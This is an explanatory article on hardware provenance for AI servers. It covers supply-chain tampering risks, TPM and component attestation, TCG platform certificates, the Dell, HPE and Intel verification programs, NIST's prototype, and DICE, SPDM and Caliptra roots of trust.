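# Hardware provenance, component attestation and trusted supplier programs

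## What would it take to prove that a delivered server is the one that was built?

Hardware provenance is the history of a device and its parts from manufacture to the present owner, including any changes made along the way. Buyers of servers, AI accelerators and network equipment want evidence of that history because many people handle a computer before anyone switches it on, and few of them work for the company whose brand it carries. One way to get this evidence is component attestation, in which the device produces a signed report on its identity and code for another party to judge. Another is a trusted supplier program, in which a buyer or a government examines the companies that make and handle the equipment.

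*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a device as having integrity if it is genuine and nobody has changed it in an unauthorized or unexpected way. It defines provenance as the comprehensive history of the device from creation to ownership. A server can have integrity even if nobody can account for three weeks it spent in a warehouse, and a server with a complete history can lack integrity because somebody replaced a part without permission. According to the guide, most organizations look only at the visible state of a computer and accept the rest without a technical check. NIST built a prototype with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and other vendors to show how such a check could work during acceptance testing, between delivery and installation.

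### One order, from chip to data center

A buyer might order 1,000 servers, each with eight graphics processing units (GPUs). Someone who wants to tamper with the order would be most interested in seven kinds of part.

| Part | What it does | What a bad one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Runs the operating system and directs the other parts | Read or alter whatever the server computes |
| GPU | Does most of the arithmetic in AI work | Corrupt results, or simply be a worn-out chip sold as new |
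| Memory module | Holds data in use, on a small plug-in board | Expose the data that passes through it |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A separate small computer for managing the server remotely | Give an outsider control beneath the operating system |
| Network card | Connects the server to the network | Copy or redirect traffic |
| Firmware flash chip | Stores firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the machine | Load altered code before any security software runs |
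| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A security chip that holds keys and signs records of the code that ran | Give false assurance about everything above |

If each server has two processors, 32 memory modules and eight network cards, the order contains 50,000 parts, including the GPUs but not smaller components.

The "chip maker" at the start of the route is several companies. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI GPUs, contracts out every phase of manufacture. Its annual report for fiscal year 2026 names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as firms that assemble, test and package its products. Those suppliers buy most of the raw materials. At this stage, a design engineer or a foundry employee could change the circuit, and someone in testing or packaging could pass off a rejected chip as a good one.

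The board maker solders the BMC, the flash chip and often the TPM onto the motherboard. A worker there can fit a substitute, add a component that the drawings do not show, or write altered firmware into the flash. The original equipment manufacturer (OEM), which sells the server under its own name, then installs the processors, GPUs, memory and cards, loads the final firmware and records the serial numbers. An OEM insider can therefore swap a part and change the record to match, which is much harder for anyone later in the supply chain.

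An integrator then mounts the servers in racks, cables them and may change network cards or update firmware at the buyer's request. These legitimate changes make the server differ from the factory record, so the buyer can't distinguish an upgrade from a malicious swap unless the integrator documents the work. Resellers also handle servers between the factory and the buyer. In a hypothetical case from Boyens and colleagues, a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before and rushes to install them at night and on weekends, with help from the reseller's technicians. The new servers run 25% slower and send traffic to foreign addresses where the company has no business. The reseller finds counterfeit components in its own warehouse, and a security firm finds malware in a sample server. The reseller may have been honest but deceived by its own suppliers. NIST's list of threats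 includes front companies that pose as legitimate suppliers for this purpose.

The carrier has the servers for days or weeks, while neither the sender nor the recipient is watching them. Interdiction means diverting goods during this time, altering them and sending them on. Theft is the better-documented danger. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. Altering a server and returning it unnoticed takes more skill than stealing it, but both require the same access.

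At the data center, receiving staff unpack the servers and technicians install them. Technicians also replace failed parts for years afterwards, and every spare comes through its own chip maker, warehouse and carrier. Boyens and colleagues therefore include replacement parts and upgrades in their scheme.

Along this whole route, a server is ordinarily identified by a label, which can be moved to another machine. In March 2026 the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an alleged scheme to send restricted AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the conspirators staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses so that auditors would believe the real servers were still there. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, two people allegedly used a hair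 dryer to remove serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). In this case the customer allegedly deceived the manufacturer, but a dishonest seller could just as easily move a sticker to deceive a customer.

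### Four separate claims

The claim that a delivered server is "the one that was built" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

*This part is genuine* means that the company named on the part made it. A used GPU stolen from somebody else's server is still genuine.

The claim that a delivered server has the same set of parts that left the factory is false if someone has swapped one genuine memory module for another of the same model, even if the server works exactly as before. The claim can also be true of a server that was sabotaged in the factory.

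*The firmware is the expected version.* This must be checked separately from whether the hardware is genuine, because a genuine BMC can run altered code and a counterfeit card can hold an exact copy of the official code. Even the expected version may be unsafe, since an official release may contain a flaw that attackers already know.

Proof would require showing that nothing physical has been added or changed. An interposer, a device that sits between two components and can read or change the signals between them, may leave every original part genuine, present and running the right firmware.

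NIST's definition of integrity covers all four but allows authorized changes. Sellers' assurances tend to cover fewer. A buyer told that a server is "verified" needs to know which claim the seller means.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A buyer can therefore check a firmware image of many megabytes by comparing 64 digits. A hash of code or configuration, recorded before the code runs, is called a *measurement*.

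On its own a hash tells the buyer nothing about who produced the file. An attacker who can replace the firmware on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures fill this gap. The signer holds two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Writing H for the hash function and *m* for the message, the signer computes

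*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and anyone else can run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*). The test succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. Whether the message is true is another matter, since a signature on a false parts list verifies as well as one on a true list.

A public key is only a long number, so the buyer also needs a reason to connect it with a particular company or device. A certificate, which is a short message signed by a certificate authority, provides that reason by pairing a public key with its owner's name. Authorities have certificates too, which creates a chain. For one GPU in the order, the buyer's software might check that the maker's production authority signed the GPU's certificate, and that the maker's root authority signed the production authority's certificate. The chain ends at the root authority's public key, which the buyer obtained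 earlier by a separate route and stored. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call such a stored key a trust anchor in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework from the body that sets internet standards. One trust anchor is enough for all 8,000 GPUs. Relying on so few keys also makes the arrangement fragile, because a thief who obtains the production authority's private key can certify counterfeits that pass every check.

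Certificates are also easy to copy. A counterfeiter can read the certificate out of one real GPU and store it in a hundred fakes, so showing a certificate proves very little. The private key is much harder to copy if the chip keeps it inside, so a sound test makes the device use that key on the spot.

### The root of trust and the TPM

Inside the server a different sort of chain does the measuring. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose starting code sits in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and then runs it. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system and runs that. Each stage records the next before handing over control, so altered code cannot prevent the record of its own hash. Nothing measures the starting code. It belongs to the *root of trust*, the small piece of hardware and fixed code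 that every later check relies on. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), from the industry body behind the TPM, puts the limit plainly: a root of trust "cannot create meaningful Evidence about itself". Somebody outside the device, normally the maker, has to vouch for it. (The root authority in a certificate chain is an organization with a key. A root of trust is a thing inside the machine.)

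The TPM keeps the record. It has a set of registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the TPM combines it with the old contents:

new value = H(old value, *m*)

After the hashes of the bootloader and the operating system have been added, the register's value depends on both hashes and their order. Malware that starts later cannot restore the value expected from clean code, because it would have to find an input that makes the hash function produce that value. The registers reset only when the machine restarts. However, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the TPM relies on another component to supply the hashes, and a corrupted first stage could supply the hash of clean code while running something else.

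The TPM uses two keys so that a remote program can trust its record, an arrangement that *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes from a server fleet operator's point of view. The maker gives each TPM a unique *endorsement key*, which decrypts but does not sign, and a certificate for it. The owner then has the TPM create an *attestation key*, which signs only reports of the register values. To confirm that both keys belong to the same chip, the checking program encrypts a secret with the public half of the endorsement key and names the attestation key in the same challenge. Only the TPM with the matching private half can recover the secret, and it releases the secret only if it also holds the named attestation key. A correct reply ties the attestation key to a chip that the maker certified.

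All of this shows that the TPM is genuine, but not which server it is in. On some boards, the TPM is a plug-in module that a technician can move in a minute. Tying it to a particular server also requires a platform certificate, which is a signed list of the computer's components.

### Attestation as a division of labor

Attestation is the procedure by which a device reports on itself and someone else judges the report. Birkholz and colleagues divide it into roles, which the Trusted Computing Group also uses. The *attester* is the device under examination, here one of the 1,000 servers. The *verifier* is the party or program that judges its report. An *endorser*, usually a manufacturer, signs statements about the device that the device cannot make for itself, such as the certificate for an endorsement key. A *reference-value provider* supplies the measurements that an untampered device should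 report; for the main firmware, this is normally the OEM. A *relying party* acts on the verdict, for example by letting the server onto the network. A buyer checking a delivery may well be both verifier and relying party.

The verifier first sends the server a fresh, unpredictable number, called a *nonce*. The server's TPM signs the nonce together with its register values. The verifier then checks that the nonce is the one it sent, the signature is valid, the signing key traces back to a stored trust anchor, and the register values match the reference values. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a valid report before altering the server and replay it afterward.

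However, a nonce only shows that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be older. A server that started up a month ago can still sign the measurements it took then. A buyer who wants current measurements at delivery should restart the server first. A nonce also doesn't stop an impostor from forwarding the buyer's request to a real server elsewhere and passing back its answer.

A server with eight GPUs contains many small computers, each of which may produce its own report. A *lead attester* inside the server collects these reports and sends them on. The Trusted Computing Group's framework permits it to reformat and re-sign them, but the verifier then relies on the lead attester as well as on each part. Under the framework, the relying party may also refuse a server if a report lists a device that has no reference value, such as a plugged-in storage device, but this check depends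 on the device identifying itself.

Even a perfect report may come from the wrong machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A server buyer has the same problem, because the maker endorses every device it sells and an endorsement therefore can't show which ones belong to the buyer. To recognize these 1,000 servers, the verifier needs a list of their individual keys, and the list has to reach the buyer by a route that the people handling the servers can't tamper with.

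An endorser's claims about a chip are only as reliable as the factory's security. If the maker generates a private key outside the chip and copies it in, employees or intruders might get hold of the key while it is outside. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections at this stage that range from secure enclaves in silicon to a building with locked doors. Generating the key inside the chip removes most of this danger, but the factory must still protect the public key from tampering on its way to the certificate authority. Otherwise, an attacker can substitute their own key and have the maker certify it.

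### How far cryptography reaches

Attestation can directly test two of the four claims, that the parts are genuine and that the firmware is the right code. A part with its own private key and a maker's certificate can be shown to be genuine, provided the factory protected the key. Many parts have no such key. An ordinary memory module, for example, is identified by a stored serial number, which a counterfeiter can copy as easily as a sticker. The evidence is strongest for firmware, because comparing hashes shows whether two pieces of code are exactly the same. But the comparison covers only the code that was measured, and it relies on the reference-value provider to say correctly which code should run.

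A buyer can partly prove that a server arrived with the same parts it had when it left the factory. The buyer compares the parts that arrived with a signed factory list, which an attacker cannot edit without breaking the signature. A match is strong evidence for parts that prove their identity with a cryptographic key, but weak evidence for parts that only report a serial number. In both cases, the buyer must trust whoever compiled the list.

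Electronic attestation mostly cannot prove that nothing physical has been added or changed. Wisehart, who is enthusiastic about attestation, concedes that physical attacks such as memory taps remain a problem, and Boyens and colleagues exclude from their guide any protection that the customer cannot verify electronically. If an interposer reports nothing, the verifier has nothing to compare. To find one, someone who knows what the board should look like has to open the case. A buyer who skips this inspection is trusting the people who had the server before it arrived.

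## How does a factory-signed certificate show that the parts have not been swapped?

At the end of assembly, the OEM creates a platform certificate, a signed list of the server's parts, and ties it to the TPM inside the machine. When the server arrives, the buyer's software identifies the installed parts and compares them with the list.

### What the certificate contains

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines version 1.1 of the format and separates required fields from optional ones. The fields below matter most to a server buyer.

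| Field | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The organization that signed the certificate, normally the OEM | Yes |
| Holder | A reference to the endorsement key certificate of the computer's TPM | Yes |
| Manufacturer, model and version | The make of computer | Yes |
| Validity period | Start and end dates, which should span the machine's working life | Yes |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the other fields | Yes |
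| Serial number | The number that the customer can see on the machine | No |
| Component list | The parts, with details of each | No |
| Revocation address | Where to find out whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate | No |

A laptop certificate from the NIST prototype shows how the issuer and holder fields work together. The laptop is from HP Inc., the PC maker, not Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The issuer is a test authority at HP Inc., and the holder field points to a certificate from Infineon, which made the laptop's TPM. Infineon vouches for the chip, and HP Inc. vouches that the chip is in this laptop, so the buyer needs a trust anchor for each company. The holder field also prevents an attacker from presenting one server with another's certificate, because the presented server's TPM lacks the matching endorsement key.

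The component list is optional because the format was originally meant to identify the TPM and the startup code around it. The specification groups the list with properties that are "not security related". An OEM can therefore issue a certificate that meets the standard but is useless for detecting swapped parts. The serial number is also optional unless a company wants to match certificates to the machines it owns, so a buyer should ask for both the component list and the serial number.

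Detecting a swap also depends on how detailed the list is. Sample data in the US National Security Agency's *Tutorial* describes a laptop's drive by maker and model but gives no serial number, so any other drive of that model would match the entry.

Each entry also has a code for the type of component and a reference to the registry that defines the code. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) is the general registry. Its code 00020001, which appears in the HP Inc. certificate, means a chassis. Three other registries cover storage devices, devices on the PCI Express (PCIe) bus that connects plug-in cards, and SMBIOS, a set of tables in which firmware describes the computer to its operating system. The Trusted Computing Group explains that the verifier can learn from the registries how the issuer collected the information. Without this information, two programs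 might describe the same drive differently, which would lead to a false report of a swap.

### Changes made after the factory

An integrator who replaces the network cards in all 1,000 servers can document the work with a *delta certificate*, which lists only the parts that have changed and refers to the certificate it amends. A reseller who makes another change can add a second delta certificate that refers to the first. The buyer's software starts with the OEM's list and applies each change in turn:

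expected parts = (previous list − removed parts) + added parts

A delta certificate must keep the manufacturer, model, version, serial number and expiry date of the original certificate. Its issuer must not alter or replace the TPM. If a technician replaces the TPM, or a motherboard with the TPM soldered to it, the server no longer matches the certificate's holder field and needs a new platform certificate.

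Anyone can issue a delta certificate. A thief who swaps a network card could sign one that describes the swap accurately, and the signature would be mathematically valid. For the buyer's software to reject it, the buyer has to keep a list of the companies allowed to make changes. The list gives no protection against a dishonest company that is on it.

Version 1.1 permits only *attribute certificates*, which contain no public key and rely on the TPM's. A *key certificate* contains a public key along with the list of parts, so the device can prove that the certificate belongs to it by signing with the matching private key. The Trusted Computing Group recommends the attribute form when the certificate's facts and the key have different lifetimes, as they often do in a server, whose parts may change several times while the TPM keeps the same endorsement key.

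NSA's *Which Spec Version?* shows that version 1.0 allowed both forms, version 1.1 dropped the key form as redundant, and version 2.0, published in July 2024, restored it. Version 2.0 also introduced *traits*, labeled pieces of information that an issuer can attach to a component or to the whole computer. Earlier versions had a fixed set of fields. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) presented traits as a way to make the format extensible and proposed adding the fields that the US government wanted in hardware parts lists.

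Version 2.1 followed in January 2026. It seems to be a revision rather than a redesign, because NSA's software treats 2.0 and 2.1 as one family with the same component list structure. The current format can also tie a certificate to roots of trust other than a TPM, such as DICE, which derives a device's keys from a built-in secret and the code it boots.

Adoption of version 2.1 will take time. NSA recommends it for new work, but *paccor*, NSA's free tool for creating and checking platform certificates, still produces version 1.1 by default.

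### Checking a delivery

The buyer's software first checks the signatures by following the platform certificate's chain up to the OEM's root authority and the endorsement key certificate's chain up to the TPM maker's. Boyens and colleagues advise buyers to get the right chain from the manufacturer, since a genuine machine will fail the check if a certificate is missing from the chain.

Next, the software confirms that this server's TPM has the endorsement key named in the holder field. The reliable way is the encrypted-secret challenge that also ties an attestation key to its TPM. Comparing only the serial number of the endorsement key certificate is weaker, because an altered machine could present a copy of the certificate.

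The software then reads the installed parts. NSA's *Collect hardware data with the component class registry libraries* describes tools that gather this inventory from the SMBIOS tables, PCIe devices and drives of a running machine, without anyone opening the case. Microsoft tells computer makers to plan SMBIOS data carefully before filling in the fields with tools from firmware vendors, so some of the inventory is just what the maker entered, while other entries come from the parts themselves.

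Finally, the software compares the inventory with the expected list. It should flag any listed part that is missing and any part that is present but not listed.

### A memory module with a copied serial number

Suppose a server's factory list includes a memory module with serial number 4C1A09E2. While the server is in transit, someone replaces the module with an altered one of the same make and model, with serial number 7B33D510. When the server starts, its firmware reads the serial number from a small chip on the module and puts it in the SMBIOS tables. The software finds 7B33D510 there instead of the 4C1A09E2 on the factory list, and the server fails the check.

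A more careful attacker copies the contents of the small chip on the original module to the chip on the replacement, using cheap, widely sold equipment. The server then passes every check with the altered module inside. The OEM's signature is valid because the certificate hasn't changed, the TPM passes its test because nobody has touched it, and the firmware reads and correctly reports the copied value, 4C1A09E2.

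The certificate still reveals when a thief has replaced expensive modules with cheap ones, a reseller has made undocumented changes, or an OEM has shipped the wrong configuration by mistake. It also makes large-scale tampering more laborious, because each of the order's 32,000 memory modules has its own serial number and an attacker would have to prepare every replacement for a specific server. But copying one serial number is enough if the attacker needs to get into only a single server.

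### The Dell, HPE and Intel programs

Dell and HPE sell servers with factory certificates, while Intel runs a service that several OEMs can use.

| | Dell Secured Component Verification | HPE platform certificates | Intel Transparent Supply Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Dell's manufacturing authority | HPE | Intel, using data from the OEM |
| Where the certificate is | In the server's BMC | On the server | On Intel's web portal |
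| What reads the inventory | Dell's tool, through the BMC | HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool (PCVT), running on the server | Intel's tools, running on the server under Windows or Linux |
| Parts covered | Motherboard, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, BMC, TPM and PCIe add-on cards | The hardware that HPE recorded at the factory | Motherboard, chassis, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network devices and add-in cards |
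| Who can verify | Anyone with the tool and access to the BMC | Anyone with administrative access to the server | Customers with a portal account |

Dell describes its program as a way to verify that a server matches what the factory made. During assembly, the server's BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC, creates a private key, and Dell signs a certificate for it. On delivery, Dell's tool checks the certificate chain and then challenges the BMC to prove it has the private key. If either test fails, the tool stops before checking the parts. Otherwise, it compares the server's inventory with the certificate and logs every mismatch. None of this requires a network connection to Dell. Management software can also download the certificate and the inventory from the BMC, which helps with an order of 1,000 servers.

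This design relies heavily on the BMC, which stores the certificate, protects the key and passes on the inventory. An attacker who controlled the BMC and left its key usable might be able to report the parts listed in the certificate even if some had been swapped.

HPE also stores the certificate on the server. PCVT is open source, and an administrator can start the server from a disc image that contains it, even at a site with no outside connection. This way, the buyer doesn't have to trust the operating system that came with the server, though the inventory still depends on the server's firmware. PCVT also checks the certificates that HPE issues for two keys in the TPM, one that identifies the server and one that signs its attestation reports.

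According to a comparison published by Dell, which has an obvious interest in the result, Dell's tool takes about 31 seconds per server and HPE's takes up to almost 11 minutes. At those rates, checking 1,000 servers one after another would take about nine hours with Dell's tool and could take more than seven days with HPE's. A buyer could shorten either job by checking many servers at once.

Under Intel's arrangement, the OEM or its contract manufacturer runs Intel's software in the factory and sends the resulting files to Intel. Intel signs them at its own secure facility and puts them on the portal, where the customer looks them up by serial number (Intel, 2025). Because the record is kept away from the server, someone who intercepts the server can't reach the record. But Intel signs what the factory sends, so if a factory employee fits a substitute part before the software runs, Intel's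 signature will cover the substitute.

According to Intel's documentation, the TPM check compares the TPM's endorsement key serial number with the one in the certificate. A buyer who wants stronger evidence could also use other software to challenge the TPM. Access is also narrower than for the other two programs, because registration on the portal begins with an email invitation from Intel.

All three programs appear to be active. Dell's manual for Secured Component Verification covers releases up to version 1.8. HPE's *Do you want to defend applications and data before your server is built?* announces support for only some models of Gen12, the company's latest ProLiant servers. Buyers may also have to order the certificate specially, since SiliconANGLE (2023) described it as part of HPE's Server Security Optimization Service. Intel still offers Transparent Supply Chain, and says that Lenovo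 builds on it and Meta uses it to check employees' devices. Intel is replacing its graphical Auto Verify Tool with a Local Verify Tool. In 2025 it also launched a separate program, Assured Supply Chain, initially for certain PC processors.

Coverage of GPUs is less clear because neither Dell's nor Intel's list of parts names them. Dell's manual applies to the PowerEdge R760xa, a model designed to hold GPU cards, and Dell's list includes PCIe add-on cards, so the certificate should cover a GPU in that form. Servers with eight GPUs usually carry them as modules on a separate board. A certificate might list those modules individually, list only the board or omit both, so it might not protect the most expensive parts in the order. The buyer can find out by asking the OEM for a sample certificate from the exact model before signing the contract.

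### What NIST's laboratory tested

The NIST prototype is the main public trial that combines these tools. Boyens and colleagues began with laptops from Dell, HP Inc. and Lenovo, then added three servers: a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine built on an Intel server board. Seagate contributed three 18-terabyte hard drives in an external enclosure. None of the servers was a GPU system.

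In the first of the team's three scenarios, the manufacturer or the customer creates the certificate. The laboratory initially used PACCOR to make certificates for the Dell and HP Inc. laptops, but both companies later supplied laptops with certificates already installed. Intel's service provided the records for Intel machines, and the Dell and HPE servers came with certificates from the factory.

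In the second scenario, acceptance testing, an administrator receives a computer through a channel that nobody can verify, such as a shop, and boots it over the network into a system that contains the checking tools. Boyens and colleagues recommend keeping the computer on an isolated network until it passes. For the Dell and HP Inc. laptops, the team used NSA's Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up (HIRS). Its software on the computer reads the TPM certificate and identifies the components. Its server software compares the results with the platform certificate and, if they match, issues a certificate for the computer's attestation key.

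When NIST published the guide in 2022, NSA described HIRS as a proof of concept for testing and development. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* nonetheless directs PC customers to HIRS if they want to check a machine without using Dell's own service.

The third scenario repeats the checks while the computer is in use, and the team also tested whether the tools could detect a problem. Intel's tool reported a failure when they gave it a component file from a different computer, and the check also failed when they used the wrong platform certificate. For HIRS, they registered a virtual machine, changed its simulated hardware and confirmed that the monitoring system detected the change. They also took the cover off an HP Inc. laptop that has a sensor to detect this, and the laptop locked itself until an administrator unlocked it.

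The laboratory also handled legitimate changes in three ways. With HIRS, the computer's owner issued a delta certificate. With Intel's service, an administrator uploaded the new configuration and Intel produced new files. For Dell servers, a Dell technician recorded the new parts and Dell signed the updated list. The buyer relies on its own staff to describe a change accurately with HIRS and Intel's service, and on Dell's technician for Dell servers.

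These results show that the tools work together and detect a simple mismatch, but they give little indication of how the tools would fare against an attacker. Boyens and colleagues call their analysis "neither a comprehensive test of all security components nor a red-team exercise". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Giving a tool the wrong file resembles a careless swap, in which the serial number changes. The team did not stage any failures with a part made to imitate another, so they did not test whether the tools would detect a copied serial number.

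### Making the parts sign for themselves

To guard against copied serial numbers, each part can prove its identity with its own private key, as the Seagate drives in NIST's laboratory did. Seagate puts two certificates in each drive at the factory, one to identify the drive and one to report on its firmware. The server's software checks that the first certificate chains back to Seagate, then has the drive sign a challenge. A fake with only a copied serial number and certificate lacks the private key needed to sign it.

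The challenge in the laboratory was a timestamp, which is fresh but predictable, so an attacker who briefly had the genuine drive could, in principle, collect signatures for future times and replay them from a fake. The firmware check that followed used 16 random bytes, which the attacker could not have guessed. The drive signed these bytes along with hashes of its firmware, and the software compared the hashes with values the project team had received in advance.

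Any genuine Seagate drive would pass this test, so the buyer still needs the factory list to know which drive belongs in this server. Since version 1.1 of the format, an entry in the component list can refer to the component's own certificate. The verifier can then require the specific key that the OEM recorded at the factory, which is harder for an attacker to copy onto a replacement than a serial number.

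Boyens and colleagues expected to extend this approach to more components through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets a part prove its identity and report its measurements to the rest of the computer. HPE has moved in that direction, and its server security guide covers both SPDM authentication and platform certificates. But SPDM helps only when a part has a processor to run it and a protected key to sign with, and an ordinary memory module has neither.

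## How can a chip prove its own identity?

To prove its identity with a signature, a chip needs a private key that only it holds. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, creates such keys with very little hardware. It needs a secret number, startup code that nobody can change, and a lock that hides the secret once the startup code has used it. DICE also makes most of the keys depend on the firmware, so a chip running altered firmware cannot sign as though it were running the original.

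### From a secret number to a chain of keys

The Trusted Computing Group calls the secret number the *unique device secret* (UDS). The factory usually burns it into one-time-programmable fuses, although some chips regenerate part of it from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a public guide for implementers, requires a secret of at least 256 bits and sets out what happens each time the chip starts:

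1. The startup code hashes the first piece of changeable firmware, along with its configuration.
2. It combines this hash with the UDS to produce a second secret, the *compound device identifier* (CDI).
3. It derives a key pair from the UDS, then locks the UDS until the next restart.
4. It derives another key pair from the CDI and uses the UDS private key to sign a certificate for the CDI public key. The certificate also lists the measurements.
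5. It destroys the UDS private key and starts the firmware, passing on the CDI and the certificate.

Leaving aside some minor inputs, the second step is

CDI₁ = KDF(UDS, H(firmware₁, configuration₁))

where H is a hash function and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. Nobody can work backward from the CDI to the UDS. The firmware can repeat the procedure for the next program it starts, using its own CDI in place of the UDS:

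CDIₙ₊₁ = KDF(CDIₙ, H(firmwareₙ₊₁, configurationₙ₊₁))

Each layer signs a certificate for the next, then destroys its own CDI or locks it away before handing over control.

Suppose an administrator updates a GPU's first firmware from version 1.0 to version 1.1. With invented and shortened values, the results might look like this:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| UDS public key | 52ae… | 52ae… |
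| Hash of firmware and configuration | 3fa2… | b71c… |
| CDI (secret) | 90d4… | 1e68… |
| CDI public key | 6c05… | d2f9… |
| What the certificate states | 6c05… belongs to firmware 3fa2… | d2f9… belongs to firmware b71c… |

The UDS key pair stays the same, so a verifier can still recognize the GPU, but everything that depends on the hash changes. An attacker who alters one byte of version 1.1 also changes the hash, which gives the altered firmware another CDI and key. To sign with the genuine version's key, the altered firmware would need the UDS, which the startup code locked before that firmware ran. The altered firmware still receives a valid certificate, but the certificate lists the hash of the altered code, and the verifier rejects any hash that is not among its reference values.

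*Secure boot*, not DICE, stops altered firmware from running. Each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run code that fails the check.

DICE also limits the damage from a leak. If a flaw in version 1.0 lets an attacker steal that version's CDI, the attacker can impersonate a GPU running version 1.0 but cannot compute the key for version 1.1. A verifier that stops accepting version 1.0 will therefore reject the attacker.

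### What the factory certifies

Anyone can build a chip with a secret number and a chain of certificates, so the chain is useful only if the maker has certified the UDS key at the top. This certified identity is called an *initial device identifier*, or IDevID, a term from the IEEE 802.1AR networking standard.

Google's guide allows several ways to create a chip's secret and certificate. A secure facility can generate both in advance and have the factory load them into the chip. The factory then needs no certificate authority, but the facility has every secret until it destroys its copies. The chip can instead make its own secret by combining its own randomness with some from outside, and output only its public key, which a certificate authority in the factory certifies. A maker can also store a hash of each public key and have an online authority issue certificates on request. An attacker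 who can add a hash to the maker's database can then obtain a certificate for a counterfeit.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. According to the specification, version 1.0 did not fully prevent an attacker from substituting their own key on the way to the certificate authority, whereas version 2.0 protects the integrity of the chip's certificate request.

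The equipment that loads the secrets could also put the same UDS into several chips, and the verifier could not tell them apart. Theft of a UDS is worse because firmware hashes are not secret, so a thief with the UDS can compute the chip's key for any firmware version and sign reports of clean firmware from any machine. Caliptra makes this harder by encrypting the UDS in the fuses with a key built into the circuit. A thief who reads the fuses would also need that key, but someone in the factory might have access to both.

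The IDevID certificate cannot be renewed and expires on the last day of 9999. To depend on it less, a new owner can have Caliptra burn fresh random numbers into two sets of fuses. After a restart, the chip combines these numbers with its original secret, the UDS, to produce a *local device identifier*, or LDevID. Someone who copied the UDS in the factory cannot compute the LDevID's key. The owner records the LDevID and checks the chip against it from then on.

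The recording step is vulnerable because a thief with the UDS could submit a forged LDevID over the network. A buyer receiving 1,000 servers should therefore enroll them over an isolated connection to the actual machines. Each fuse also works only once, so earlier owners of a second-hand server may have used them all.

### Questioning a part over SPDM

The Distributed Management Task Force, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). In one of the buyer's servers, the BMC might use it to question a GPU as follows:

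| Step | The BMC requests | The GPU returns |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The SPDM versions it supports | A list, from which the BMC picks one |
| Capabilities | The functions it supports | Whether it can, for example, sign challenges and report measurements |
| Certificates | Its certificate chain | A chain from its own key up to the maker's root authority |
| Challenge | A signature over a fresh nonce | A signature over the nonce and the earlier messages |
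| Measurements | Some or all of its measurements, with another nonce | The measurements, with a signature |

After the capabilities step, the two sides agree on cryptographic algorithms. An attacker on the connection might delete the stronger algorithms from the GPU's list to force the use of a weaker one. The GPU's signature covers the earlier messages as the GPU sent and received them, so the BMC would discover the change when it checked the signature against its own copy of those messages.

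A verifier outside the server can check the GPU's signatures too if the BMC forwards them, but it relies on the BMC to report which slot the GPU occupies. SPDM can also set up an encrypted session with the GPU, so that a device on the connection can't read or alter the session's messages. The session does not protect data the GPU sends by other means.

Buyers who want to issue their own certificates have had to use a different method for each vendor. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a new specification in which a chip creates a key pair and ties its certificate request to its attested identity and measured state. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, expects SPDM 1.5 to include this specification.

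### Why four companies began Caliptra

SPDM standardizes requests for proof of identity, but each component's response depends on the root of trust inside it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell each put a separate security chip in their servers, while no standard existed for a root of trust inside the processors themselves. According to the Caliptra specification, a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate chip's checks by placing an interposer on the wires to the flash memory. Interfering with the connection between two circuits on the same chip is much harder.

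Cloud companies also had to manage many incompatible designs. Hot Chips' *Caliptra* (2023), a set of conference slides, shows a server in which some parts have different roots of trust and others have none, and describes this variety as a massive drain on operations. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022, and that December it joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022).

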